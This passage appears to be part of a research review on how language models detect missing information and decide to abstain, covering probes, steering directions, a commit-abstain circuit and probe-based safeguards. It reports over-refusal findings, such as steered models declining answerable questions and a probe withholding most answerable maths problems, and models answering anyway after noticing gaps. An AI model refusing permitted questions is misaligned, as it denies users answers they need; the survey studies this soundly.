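When Orgad and colleagues applied each probe to the other datasets, it usually scored above 0.5 but rarely beat a much simpler method, which uses the lowest score the model assigned to any word in its answer. Transfer was clearest between tasks that need similar skills, such as different tests of factual recall or of common sense. They conclude that models have several "skill-specific" ways of representing whether an answer is true.

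Their scoring favoured transfer, which makes the failures to transfer more convincing. They scored an AUROC of 0.2 as 0.8, so a probe that ranked the answers backwards on a new dataset still counted as a success.

But a probe can transfer to another task without beating the simple method. In Mistral 7B Instruct, the simple method has an AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA, so a probe trained on another task that only matches it still carries information. On two common-sense tests, WinoBias and Winogrande, the simple method scores 0.53 and 0.48, so a probe that only matches it there does about as well as guessing. The common-sense results are therefore better evidence of separate signals than the results on factual recall, where the probes and the word scores could both reflect one general signal of confidence.

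The same study suggests that models are better at detecting a missing memory than a false one. It sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to identify different patterns of error. The probes detected questions that produced more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. A model that has learned a false fact has no gap to notice, so it may be confident in that fact for the same reason it is confident in true ones.

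#### Nearly unrelated directions

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) reached a similar conclusion with 16 datasets. They trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether the model would answer correctly. A probe usually did well on its own dataset but performed close to chance on others, and most of the probes' directions were nearly at right angles to one another. The main exceptions were the three sets of maths word problems and some of the factual datasets, where probes often worked on one another's questions.

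The angles are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose that each probe's direction consists of the same useful part s plus its own noise n, and that the noise in different probes is unrelated. The cosine of the angle between two such directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle, is

|s|² / (|s|² + |n|²)

If the noise is three times as long as the useful part, the cosine is 0.1, and the directions would look nearly unrelated even though they share the same useful part. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a probe trained on limited data can easily pick up this much noise.

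The probes seem to have been noisy. In Llama 3.1 8B, their accuracy on their own datasets averages only 69%, even at the best layer for each. In the smallest Llama model, the best probe for GSM8K was right 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Noise alone doesn't explain why the probes did worse on other datasets, but a shift in the scores might, since Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy with a fixed cut-off, as Heindrich and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders.

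The probes transferred better in models trained to follow instructions, and in a version of Mistral 7B trained to use an "I don't know" token. The team suggests that such training unifies different types of uncertainty. If so, training models to decline questions could have produced the shared component. The effect on accuracy within each dataset was less consistent. Averaged over the 16 datasets, accuracy at the best layer rose from 69% to 73% with instruction training in Llama 3.1 8B, stayed at 72% in Qwen3 14B, and fell from 69% to 67% with the "I don't know" token in Mistral.

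### What training on many datasets finds

A probe trained on one dataset may fail on others because it has learned that dataset's peculiarities. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by training one probe on many datasets at once in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A linear probe divides the space of hidden states with a flat boundary, called a *hyperplane*, and they looked for a single hyperplane that separates true from false answers in every task.

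A probe trained on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was 82% accurate there but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets. More probes were then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other kinds: answering factual questions from memory, summarizing texts and completing sentences. Probes that used the difference between a model's average activations for correct and incorrect answers were 70% accurate in LLaMA-2 7B, 74% in LLaMA-2 13B and 77% in Mistral 7B. Asking LLaMA-2 7B whether the answers were correct gave 65% accuracy.

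The variety of datasets mattered much more than their size. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. This supports the idea that directions learned from single datasets can share a useful part, which appears once the noise averages out. It also fits *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, where training on every kind of lie found a direction that training on one kind had missed.

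The result is also harder to achieve than a high AUROC, because the probe's cut-off had to work on tasks it had never seen. But 70% is far from perfect, and accuracy on individual datasets in LLaMA-2 7B ranged from 59% to 83%. A logistic regression probe improved from 69% to 79% when its training data included examples from the test datasets. This suggests that the hyperplane captures a component shared across tasks and that each task also has its own signals. But a probe trained on many tasks could instead be combining several separate detectors, one of which happens to work on the new task.

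The studies by Liu and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Liu and colleagues show that a partly general direction exists, and Orgad and colleagues show that training on a single task usually doesn't find it. The two studies also measured somewhat different things. The answers in the hyperplane study came from the datasets or from other models, so its probes judged whether a supplied answer was true, which doesn't necessarily show whether the model could have produced that answer itself.

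#### Training abstention from a probe

A probe's predictions about what a model has in memory can also be used for training. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict which ones a model would get right. They used it to sort the remaining questions and kept only the quarter farthest from the probe's boundary, which leaves out borderline cases and so avoids training on lucky guesses. They then fine-tuned the model to answer the questions on the "known" side and reply "I don't know" to the rest.

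The training carried over to science exam questions in SciQ. With only a prompt that allowed it to abstain, Llama 3 8B had an F1 score of 5.6% for abstention. Training raised this to 58.5%. Its F1 score for answering questions it knew fell only from 83.3% to 81.9%, so a general reluctance to answer can't explain the gain. Qwen3 8B scored 44.5% on abstention with the prompt alone, and training raised this only to 47.2%. As with missing premises in maths, training helped most where prompting had not already elicited the ability.

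The other tests were less favourable or less informative. On real search queries from Natural Questions, Llama's abstention score rose from 56.3% to 78.4%, but its score for answering fell from 61.4% to 54.0%. On the much harder SimpleQA, the abstention score reached 94.8%, but a model that can answer few of the questions can score highly by declining almost all of them. All these tests require recalling facts from memory, so they show transfer across subjects and sources of questions, but not across different grounds for abstaining.

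### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified part of how a model detects a gap in its memory. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones.

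To find general features, they scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked the features by their lowest score. The top features distinguished the two groups for all four types and were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the made-up names "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine". They found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

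These features affect whether a chat model declines to answer. The team asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly all of them, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. In one example, the model normally declined to say when the imaginary player Wilson Brown was born, but it invented an answer when the team strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama.

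The features also influence how the model retrieves facts. Later parts of the network copy information from the position of the name to the end of the prompt, and they draw on the name more when it is familiar. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made them draw on the name less, even when it was famous. Familiarity therefore seems to control both whether the model looks up a fact and whether it declines to answer.

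The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Chat training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to the response "I don't know".

#### Why familiarity is not enough

A familiar name doesn't guarantee that the information is sufficient, and an unfamiliar one doesn't mean that it is missing:

| | Enough information | Not enough information |
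|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | When LeBron James was born | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* |
| Unfamiliar name | The age of "Tania Scott", if a passage gives it | The age of "Tania Scott", with no passage |

The known-name feature would be active in both cases in the first row, and the unknown-name feature in both cases in the second. A model that relied on familiarity would respond correctly in only two of the four cases.

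The feature's position in the text also limits what it can detect. A language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at a name can't depend on anything that comes later. In "When was the player LeBron James born?", the feature is active before the model reaches "born", and it would be just as active if the question continued with something obscure about him. The model can only determine whether it knows a particular fact later, after processing the rest of the question.

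This gives a simple explanation for some invented answers. The model recognizes the name, so the signal that would make it decline stays weak, even though it never learned the fact. The problem is more general for missing quantities, because leaving one out doesn't put an unfamiliar name in the question. Every word in the question about the dog's Prednisone is familiar, even though the dog's weight is missing.

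Ferrando and colleagues note that their mechanism may be specific to recalling facts, but they also found a feature that might be more general. In Gemma 2B, they looked for features at the end of the prompt that differed between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. The best one distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature was most active on statements that, for example, the cause of a fire "remains under investigation" or a man's condition "was not disclosed".

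A single feature may therefore represent both what the model doesn't know and what a text reports as unknown. This is some of the best evidence for a signal shared across grounds, but an AUROC of 0.73 leaves many errors undetected. Those statements also say that information is unavailable, a clue that is missing when a passage just omits the answer.

### Gaps in memory and gaps in a text

Asking a model the same questions with and without a text helps separate the two kinds of gap. Orgad and colleagues used two versions of HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. The models answered from memory in one version and received helpful Wikipedia documents in the other. The table gives the AUROC of probes that predict or detect errors in each version.

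| Model | End of question, memory | End of question, documents | On the answer, memory | On the answer, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Before the models answered, their hidden states predicted memory errors much better than errors in using the documents. After they answered, the difference was much smaller. A missing memory may be detectable from the question alone, while a mistake in combining facts from documents may arise only as the model answers. One exception was Mistral 7B Instruct on Natural Questions with documents, where the probe scored 0.85 at the end of the question.

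The documents are supposed to contain what the model needs, so this compares missing knowledge with poor reading rather than with missing text. Two earlier results come closer to comparing missing knowledge with missing text. Heindrich and colleagues' SQuAD probe performed poorly on celebrities, though a shifted threshold could explain that. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found that wrong answers and unanswerable questions require different signals. Both results favour the view that models recognize missing knowledge and missing text partly separately, but P(IK) responds to a supplied article, which suggests that the signals converge at some point.

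A more direct experiment would test one model on one set of factual questions, paired with passages, under four conditions. The answer would be either in the model's memory or not, and either in the passage or not. The model would lack the information it needs only when the answer is in neither. A probe for insufficient information should single out that condition, while a probe for familiarity would respond to whether the answer is in memory, regardless of the passage.

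## From noticing a gap to declining to answer

A model could recognize different kinds of missing information separately and still make one shared decision not to answer, but only if recognition and abstention are distinct steps. Li and Gu's untrained 4B model provides some evidence that they are, because it often answered after noting in its reasoning that information was missing. Other researchers have looked for this separation in hidden states, and two teams have looked for the shared decision.

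### Impossible problems that models answer anyway

The cotangent of −540° is undefined, and the Python expression (1).startswith("1") causes an error because startswith works on text, not numbers. When asked for their values, models sometimes answer 0 for the first and True for the second. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, asked whether such models fail to recognize the problem or recognize it and answer anyway. These questions are closest to questions with false premises, since each presupposes a value that doesn't exist, and neither is missing any information.

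Du and Hu matched possible prompts with impossible ones in 16 categories of maths and 8 of code, and recorded the hidden states of 11 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, before they replied. To find a direction that separates possible from impossible prompts, they subtracted the average hidden state for one kind from the average for the other, as is usual. But they first removed the 100 directions along which the hidden states for possible prompts varied most, which presumably reflect topic and format. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of prompt with an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.91 without the removal.

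Difficulty doesn't explain this result, because the same method scored 0.96 on impossible problems but only 0.61 at separating hard problems from easy ones. The signal also exists before chat training, since detectors for the base versions of six models averaged about 0.98 on the maths prompts.

Du and Hu then steered four models with the direction. They added it while a model responded to possible prompts, to see whether the model would start calling them invalid, and subtracted it on impossible prompts that the model had correctly called invalid. The table shows how much more often responses changed than with a random direction, in percentage points, at the steering strength that worked best.

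| Model | Maths, added | Maths, subtracted | Code, added | Code, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | under 30 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3 14B | under 30 | under 30 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B | under 30 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

These figures overstate the effect because the team chose the best steering strength after seeing the results. They also rely on a language model's labels for most of the responses. But the effect grew with strength where the team could measure it cleanly. In Mistral, adding the direction on code prompts changed 2%, 2%, 12.5% and 35% of responses at four strengths, each double the last. Most of the weak results come from models that began to produce garbled text before the steering was strong enough to change their answers.

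The steered models pointed out supposed errors in the question and rarely replied "I cannot" or "I don't know". When Du and Hu counted only such explicit refusals, the effect of steering was 5 points or less in 47 of 48 measurable cases. The direction therefore seems to represent that something is wrong with the question, which is closer to recognition than to a general readiness to decline to answer.

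Du and Hu also computed a second direction, which is closer to the decision to answer or decline. Using only impossible prompts, they took the average hidden state when a model pointed out the problem and subtracted the average when it answered. The cosine between this direction and the recognition direction averaged 0.40 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.59. Recognizing that a problem is impossible and acting on that recognition therefore seem related but distinct, although noise in either direction would also lower the cosine.

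Du and Hu put more weight on another comparison, in which the recognition direction was almost unrelated to the direction for refusing harmful requests. They conclude that the signal exists but doesn't reach the mechanism that trained models use to refuse. This explanation is weaker than it sounds, because there is little reason to expect an undefined cotangent to trigger a safety refusal.

The results also depended on why a question was unanswerable. On SQuAD questions whose passage lacks the answer, adding the direction changed the response more often than adding a random direction did, but only by 4 to 24 percentage points. Subtracting the direction could not be tested, because the unsteered models abstained on at most four of the unanswerable questions. Detectors applied to false-premise questions without retraining had AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.90.

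### Gaps that reasoning models write about

Reasoning models often write that something is missing before they reply, which makes part of this process visible. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from Li and Gu's, measured the two steps in two larger models. A judge model decided whether each response to an unanswerable question showed that the model had noticed the gap, and a second judgment recorded whether the model abstained in its final answer. Dividing the abstention rate by the detection rate gives the share of noticed gaps that led to abstention. This assumes that every abstention involved noticing the gap, which held in all 200 abstentions that annotators checked.

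The team compared the untrained models with three alternatives. The first was a prompt telling the model to check that it had all the necessary information before solving the problem. The second was reinforcement learning on problems with and without missing premises, with a penalty for false abstention. The third was the team's own method, Judge-Then-Solve, which makes the model begin with a short audit of the question. For example, in a problem where Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices, the audit identifies the number of slices in the whole pizza as missing. The audit ends with the verdict "answerable" or "unanswerable", and after "unanswerable" the model has to stop reasoning and abstain.

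| Model | Version | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Abstained if noticed | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 0.0% |
| | Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 0.4% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 0.6% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
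| | Prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 1.2% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 1.0% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 5.3% |

The untrained models answered about three-fifths of the questions where they had noticed a gap. The prompt alone nearly eliminated this failure. Mentioning unanswerable questions had a similar effect on older models in Slobodkin and colleagues' experiment.

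The near-perfect figures for Judge-Then-Solve are partly a result of its training, which rewards a reply that matches the verdict. A model that writes "unanswerable" and then answers loses points twice. The Qwen model still failed to notice more than a quarter of the gaps, so abstention isn't solved.

Acting more often on noticed gaps can't explain the whole improvement. If the untrained models had abstained every time they noticed a gap, their abstention rates would have been 45% and 53%, below the 89% and 72% they reached after training with Judge-Then-Solve. So after training, the models also noticed more gaps, or began to write about gaps they had previously detected but not mentioned.

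Judge-Then-Solve doesn't seem to have made either model better at telling the two kinds of question apart than plain reinforcement learning did. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the DeepSeek model's abstention rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97 after either kind of training. The Qwen model's correspond to 0.97 after plain reinforcement learning and 0.94 after Judge-Then-Solve. Most of Judge-Then-Solve's advantage in abstention came from a lower threshold for abstaining, which also produced more false abstentions.

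The training problems were mostly mathematical, while the tests also covered history, science and medicine. Gu and colleagues report only combined results, so success in one subject could hide failure in another.

#### Interrupting the reasoning

A model can also fail to abstain without giving an answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested five reasoning models on unanswerable maths problems from SUM. The weakest, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstained on 17% of them and invented missing details in 28%. In the other 55%, it was still reasoning when it reached the 10,000-token limit, often returning to the same missing fact.

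The team interrupted these failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of space, the model replied "I don't know" at an interruption. When asked why the question was unanswerable, models usually explained correctly. This second result is weaker evidence, because the model has just been told that the question is unanswerable. It can find the gap when told there is one, but it may not have found it before.

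Probes avoid this problem because they don't change the prompt. Their accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and was mostly above 80% by the end. When a probe's estimate passed a threshold, the team inserted a warning that the question might lack information and an instruction to stop if the reasoning depended on an assumption. Abstention rose from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest, Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points.

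The models' explanations suggest that these extra abstentions were mostly well founded. Before the warning, between 85% and 92% of each model's abstentions came with a correct reason. Afterwards, the share was between 84% and 88%, even though the models abstained up to three and a half times as often. If the warning had only made the models say "I don't know" more readily, the share should have fallen further. The models could identify most of these gaps but needed the warning to abstain.

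### Where the network chooses between answering and abstaining

These experiments show that recognition can occur without abstention, but they don't show which parts of a model connect the two. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for those parts in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its datasets, SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ, include questions whose passages lack the answer and questions nobody can answer.

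They began by measuring each model's preference just before it wrote its first word. At that point, a model has a raw score z for every word piece in its vocabulary, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The team made a list A of 17 word pieces that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and put all the others in a list C. The margin is the difference between the highest scores on the two lists:

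Δ(x) = max over C of z(x) − max over A of z(x)

A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. Qwen3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on one KUQ question. Differences between raw scores are logarithms of probability ratios, so the most likely answering word was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the most likely abstaining word. The margin measures only the first word, but its sign matched whether the full response answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

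The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. With the cut-off at zero, the models tried to answer 27% of unanswerable questions and abstained on about 30% of answerable ones.

#### Switching parts off

A language model's layers contain *attention heads*, which copy information from one word position to another, and *feed-forward blocks*, which transform the hidden state at a single position. Nguyen and colleagues preselected 72 to 87 of these parts in each model and multiplied each part's output by a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1, where 0 switches the part off.

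They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the gates, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued this training in two runs, one with added pressure to open every gate and one with added pressure to close every gate. Gates on parts that make little difference open or close with the pressure. They called a part *commitment-promoting* if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and *abstention-promoting* if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. A part had to get the same label in at least eight of ten repetitions.

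The parts that passed this test, called the commit-abstain circuit, made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model, with a median of 5.2%. The circuit's contributions alone reproduced the sign of the margin on 88% of questions.

Commitment-promoting and abstention-promoting parts were about equally common overall, but the commitment-promoting parts tended to come earlier. By 70% of the way through the network, they outnumbered the abstention-promoting parts by about two and a half to one on average. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the tendency to answer builds up first and that the later correction from the abstention-promoting parts is often too weak to reverse it.

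The same timing appears without these labels. Even on questions where the model correctly abstained, the running total of contributions favoured an answer until about 80% of the way through the network, then fell sharply. On unanswerable questions that the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90%.

The total counts only what each part adds directly to the final scores, so it doesn't show that recognition comes late. An earlier part could detect that information is missing and pass this to later parts without itself raising the score of an abstaining word. That would fit the middle-layer directions that Lavi and colleagues found with passages.

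#### What the two kinds of part do

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a part's label depends on which kind of question it raises the margin on more, not on whether it favours answering overall. Suppose a part adds nothing to the margin on answerable questions and lowers it by 2 on unanswerable ones. This part pushes the model to abstain only when it should, yet it counts as commitment-promoting, because closing its gate would make the two kinds of question harder to separate and so the gate stays open.

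This may explain a result they call counterintuitive. Removing all the commitment-promoting parts switched 31.7% of responses from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average. Strengthening the same parts threefold also made models answer more, which fits the label. False abstention fell from 32% to 21%, while answers to unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 42%. A group containing some parts that encourage answering and others that detect missing information could produce both results.

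Removing the abstention-promoting parts, by contrast, switched 17.1% of responses from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, but AUROC fell by only 0.03. These parts seem to affect the threshold for abstaining much more than the model's ability to tell the two kinds of question apart, as we'd expect from a step that controls whether the model withholds an answer. In four of the ten models, however, removing them increased abstention, slightly or substantially.

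Nguyen and colleagues selected the circuit's parts using all three datasets together. The circuit could therefore consist of parts the model uses whatever the reason for declining, or of some parts it uses for passages and others for questions nobody can answer. Repeating the search separately for each dataset would show how much the circuits overlap.

#### Transfer to HotpotQA and SelfAware

The team also trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's parts. On new questions from the same three datasets, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin with its cut-off at zero. A classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen parts from outside the circuit also scored 69%, so the circuit's parts contained more relevant information.

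They then applied the classifier to two new datasets without retraining it and included two larger models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The table averages the published accuracies over all 12 models.

| Dataset | Why questions are unanswerable | Margin | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Misleading passages replace the ones with the answer | 87% | 92% |
| SelfAware | Nobody can settle the question | 67% | 76% |

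The classifier did better than the margin for every model on both datasets. Its cut-off also worked without adjustment, unlike those of many single-dataset detectors, perhaps because its training included three different datasets.

But neither dataset adds a new reason for a question to be unanswerable. HotpotQA's unanswerable questions resemble those in SQuAD and MuSiQue, and SelfAware's resemble those in KUQ. Kamiński and colleagues found that a classifier using only vocabulary transfers well between KUQ and SelfAware, so part of the SelfAware result may come from wording. A test on maths problems with missing quantities, or on questions with false premises, would be more informative.

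### One direction from three grounds

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* searches more directly for something that different grounds for abstaining share. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, the paper derives one direction from each of three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, where the passage lacks the answer; UMWP's unsolvable maths problems; and FalseQA, which has questions with false premises.

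The cosines between these three directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions would have cosines near zero, so the three are related but far from identical. As with Kamiński and colleagues' angles, the exact values depend on how the space is scaled.

The team used *singular value decomposition* to extract the common part. They scaled the three directions to length 1, then found the line closest to all of them, meaning the line with the largest sum of squared projections onto it. That line accounted for 0.55 to 0.67 of the total squared length.

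The lowest possible share is one-third, which is what three directions at right angles would give. If every pair has the same cosine c, the share is

(1 + 2c) / 3

A share of 0.55 therefore corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.33 between pairs of directions, and a share of 0.67 to about 0.5. The shared line was closer to the SQuAD and FalseQA directions (cosines of 0.71 to 0.88) than to the maths direction (0.60 to 0.78). The three directions have more than half of their content in common, but a third or more is not shared.

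Steering the models along the shared direction made them abstain on questions they had answered without steering. The test used 100 such questions from each dataset, all of them answerable. The models abstained on 78% to 100% of the questions from the three original datasets, and on 88% to 93% of those from TriviaQA, which was not used to find the direction. With a random direction of the same size, they never abstained on more than 13%.

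Subtracting the direction reduced abstention. On unanswerable questions where the models had abstained, the rate fell from 100% to between 10% and 22%, averaged over the three datasets. But subtracting random directions also lowered it, to between 58% and 80%. Disturbing a model at random often stops it from abstaining but rarely makes it abstain, which suggests that answering is the default and abstention depends on a more fragile signal. This is consistent with the late correction that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

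### A signal of insufficiency or a switch for withholding

The TriviaQA questions all had answers that the models had been willing to give, so adding the direction caused abstention when no information was missing. This result therefore doesn't show successful detection. The direction may represent insufficient information in general, so that adding it makes a model behave as if information were missing. It may instead control whether a model withholds an answer, whatever the reason.

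The steered responses somewhat support the first explanation. Between 87% and 96% of them gave reasons to do with knowledge or the question. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama replied that there was no record of any such person, and Gemma called it a trick question. A switch that only stopped the model from answering wouldn't need to produce these reasons, though a model about to withhold an answer may supply a plausible excuse.

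In one example from Llama, the separate directions also led to different reasons for not answering. According to the passage, a network called the vBNS had installed a fast internet link in 1999, and the question was what the network installed that year. The SQuAD direction produced the response that the text contained no such information, the maths direction that the question was too vague, and the false-premise direction that the network might not exist. If this pattern holds more widely, each direction includes information about a particular reason for abstaining as well as a common tendency to abstain.

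The strongest evidence that the direction acts as a switch is its effect on small talk, which requires no particular information. But the direction could also have this effect by falsely signalling that information is missing, which would fit the reply that cited a lack of earlier context. According to the paper, abstention and safety refusal are also not fully independent, which would be surprising if the direction concerned only missing information.

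The team also selected the layer where steering produced the most abstention. As with Lavi and colleagues' directions, the result may therefore reflect the decision to withhold an answer more than the recognition that information is missing.

Subtracting averages has a more basic problem. Models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, so the difference between the two groups can include the decision to abstain as well as the recognition that led to it. The positive cosines between grounds could therefore come entirely from a shared decision to abstain. Du and Hu's second direction avoids half of this problem by comparing different responses to impossible prompts only. Avoiding the other half would require comparing answerable and unanswerable questions that the model responded to in the same way. If directions from several grounds still had positive cosines, a shared decision to abstain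 could not explain them.

The idea of a switch fits Qwen3.5 poorly. The model expressed some form of abstention on 88% of the steered questions from the three original datasets, but this included 60% where it also gave an answer and only 28% where it withheld one completely. Nearly all of the mixed responses rejected the question's premise and then answered anyway. The direction changed how Qwen3.5 described the question more reliably than it stopped the model from answering. Llama withheld an answer completely in 97% of its steered responses.

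## How far learned caution can be relied on

Steering or training can make a model more cautious, but developers also need to know whether that caution will extend to questions not used in training or testing. Kamiński and colleagues tested this by using their probes to determine when a model should abstain.

### A probe as a safeguard

The safeguard uses a probe to read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, then converts the probe's score into a probability that the question is unanswerable. If the probability is at least 50%, a fixed abstention message replaces the model's response. Each probe was tested on a kind of question that was missing from its training. For example, the probe tested on maths problems had been trained only on reading passages and on questions nobody can answer.

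The test used 2,368 questions, half of them unanswerable. A response counted as correct if it abstained on an unanswerable question or gave the right answer to an answerable one.

| | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 37.8% | 37.8% | 42.7% | 31.5% |
| Model with a one-line instruction to abstain | 63.6% | 61.1% | 66.3% | 58.2% |
| Model with the probe | 58.9% | 52.5% | 60.9% | 51.5% |

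The probe beat the unaided model by 15 to 21 percentage points but scored 5 to 9 points below the instruction, which, unlike the probe, needs no labelled examples or access to hidden states. Even the gain over the unaided model makes the probe look better than it is, because a program that abstained on every question would score 50%, only slightly less than Granite and Ministral scored with the probe.

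In Qwen and Granite, which the team examined more closely, the probe triggered abstention on 94–99% of maths problems and on no SQuAD questions. It therefore had no effect on reading comprehension, and in maths it was almost the same as always abstaining. The scores had shifted between datasets, as they did with Lavi and colleagues' directions. The table shows what happens when the threshold changes.

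| Model | Threshold | Correct abstention | False abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 | 89% | 73% | 26% |
| | 0.5 | 86% | 64% | 32% |
| | 0.9 | 78% | 48% | 42% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.1 | 84% | 73% | 25% |
| | 0.5 | 73% | 59% | 33% |
| | 0.9 | 38% | 24% | 50% |

At the standard threshold of 0.5, both models declined more than half of the questions they should have answered. At least two-thirds of those were maths problems, judging by how often the probe fired on maths. Raising the threshold means fewer answerable maths problems are declined, but it can't help with SQuAD, where the threshold is already too high. The best single threshold brought Qwen to 60% overall and Granite to 55%, both still lower than with the instruction.

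Within a single dataset, the scores ranked questions better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On the mixture of datasets, the abstention rates correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.7 for Qwen and 0.6 for Granite, under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. A safeguard for a general-purpose chatbot would have to work on a similar mixture of questions.

Kamiński and colleagues advise against using the probes as a safeguard. A probe that fires too often withholds answers people need, and one that fires too rarely makes users think the model can recognize questions it can't answer.

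### Asking for the missing details

In a conversation, a model that detects missing information can ask for it. The same team tested this with their 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task piece by piece. When the probe flagged missing information, a fixed prompt made the model ask one question about the most important missing detail. A second language model chose the unrevealed detail that answered the question, and the simulated user supplied it word for word.

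These probes were trained on other conversations from the same collection, because probes trained on single questions fail in dialogue. The table shows how often each conversation ended with a correct result.

| | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Instruction to ask when unsure | 75.9% | 81.1% | 45.9% | 76.6% |
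| Recap of the user's messages before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |
| Questions when the probe fires | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Questions at random moments | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| Questions whenever information is really missing | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |

The probe was good at choosing when to ask. Information was missing 74–88% of the time when it fired, compared with 55–58% at random moments, and asking at random moments did much worse in every model. But the probe improved significantly on the unaided model only in Granite and Gemma, and it made Qwen significantly worse. The recap did better than the probe in all four models, though the difference for Ministral was negligible.

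Better detection would hardly help. Replacing the probe with a perfect detector of missing information raised success by at most 8 points, and Qwen still scored lower than it did unaided. One reason is that failing to ask does little harm when the user is about to supply the detail anyway. After the third message in the conversation about Maria's muffins, the probe estimated a 35% chance that information was missing, so Qwen answered $144. It corrected this to $108 when the next message mentioned the muffins she donates.

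Another reason is that the models often asked for the wrong thing. In 62–77% of the conversations, depending on the model, at least one question asked for something that the user's remaining details didn't cover. A model can detect that something is missing without identifying what it is. Similarly, the maths-only version of Abstain-R1 correctly declined to answer many questions but seldom explained what was wrong with them.

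Asking more persistently may help. When the models kept asking until the user had nothing left to reveal, success rose above the perfect detector's in all four models. A real system couldn't copy this policy exactly, because it wouldn't know how many details the user had left to reveal.

### What further training does to abstention

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on new facts, such as a company's records or recent news. This can destroy its ability to abstain on everything else. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *SEAT* with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which both abstained appropriately on unfamiliar questions before the fine-tuning. They trained each model separately on two sets of invented facts and one set of news from the first half of 2025.

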